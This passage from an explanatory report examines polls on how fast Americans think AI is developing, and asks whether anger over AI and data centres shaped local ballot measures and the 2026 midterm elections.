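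| AP-NORC | 24–28 September; 2,140 adults, online and by telephone; margin of error 2.9 points | Speed of AI development in the United States | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |

Most Republicans share this worry. In the AP-NORC poll, 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats said AI was developing too fast. The gap was smaller in an Economist/YouGov poll from 29 May to 1 June, in which 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats said AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov (2026)). Trump's defence of rapid development in September may have persuaded some Republicans, but the polls used different samples and wording, so the difference between them may not reflect a real change in opinion.

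Americans also rank the government's goals differently than Trump does. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority, while slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Only 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI, and 67% disapproved.

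These answers don't show that the public supports every strict rule. The Reuters/Ipsos poll made people choose between safety and staying ahead, whereas Trump's officials say the country can have both. Respondents also give up nothing by saying that safety matters, and they might answer differently if a rule delayed a medical tool they wanted. A CBS News poll, also from September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)). The discontent didn't clearly help Democrats either. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted them more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party.

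### Did AI change votes in November?

Voters sided against development in 40 of 41 local contests directly about data centres. They passed 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build them. The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these results (quoted in Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But places usually hold such a vote because a project has already caused a dispute, so they don't represent the whole country.

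The effect on Congress is much less clear. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, told a panel on 10 November that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. Yet CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported from exit polls that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. Both findings can be right, because a voter can have several major factors but only one main reason.

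Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger over data centres helped Democrats win Congress. The exit polls partly support this, since most people who opposed a data centre in their community voted Democratic. But most Republicans opposed one too, and they still mainly voted Republican. Most voters in the AP Voter Poll were exhausted and exasperated by Trump, which suggests a more general cause (PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026)).

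The super PACs' results also suggest a general swing against Republicans. In the closest races, most Republicans lost, whether they were backed by Leading the Future or by the network that wants stronger safeguards. If AI policy had decided these races, the Republicans backed by the second network should have done noticeably better. A proper test would compare similar districts with and without a data centre dispute, and check whether candidates who opposed the projects did better than others in their party.

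If few people choose a member of Congress because of AI, an administration can ignore public opinion on it without losing many votes, while investors and companies that care about little else keep lobbying. Even so, Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican who lost, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat who won, both became more sceptical of data centres as election day approached. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, took this as a sign of growing public resistance, though he had not seen either governor's private polling.
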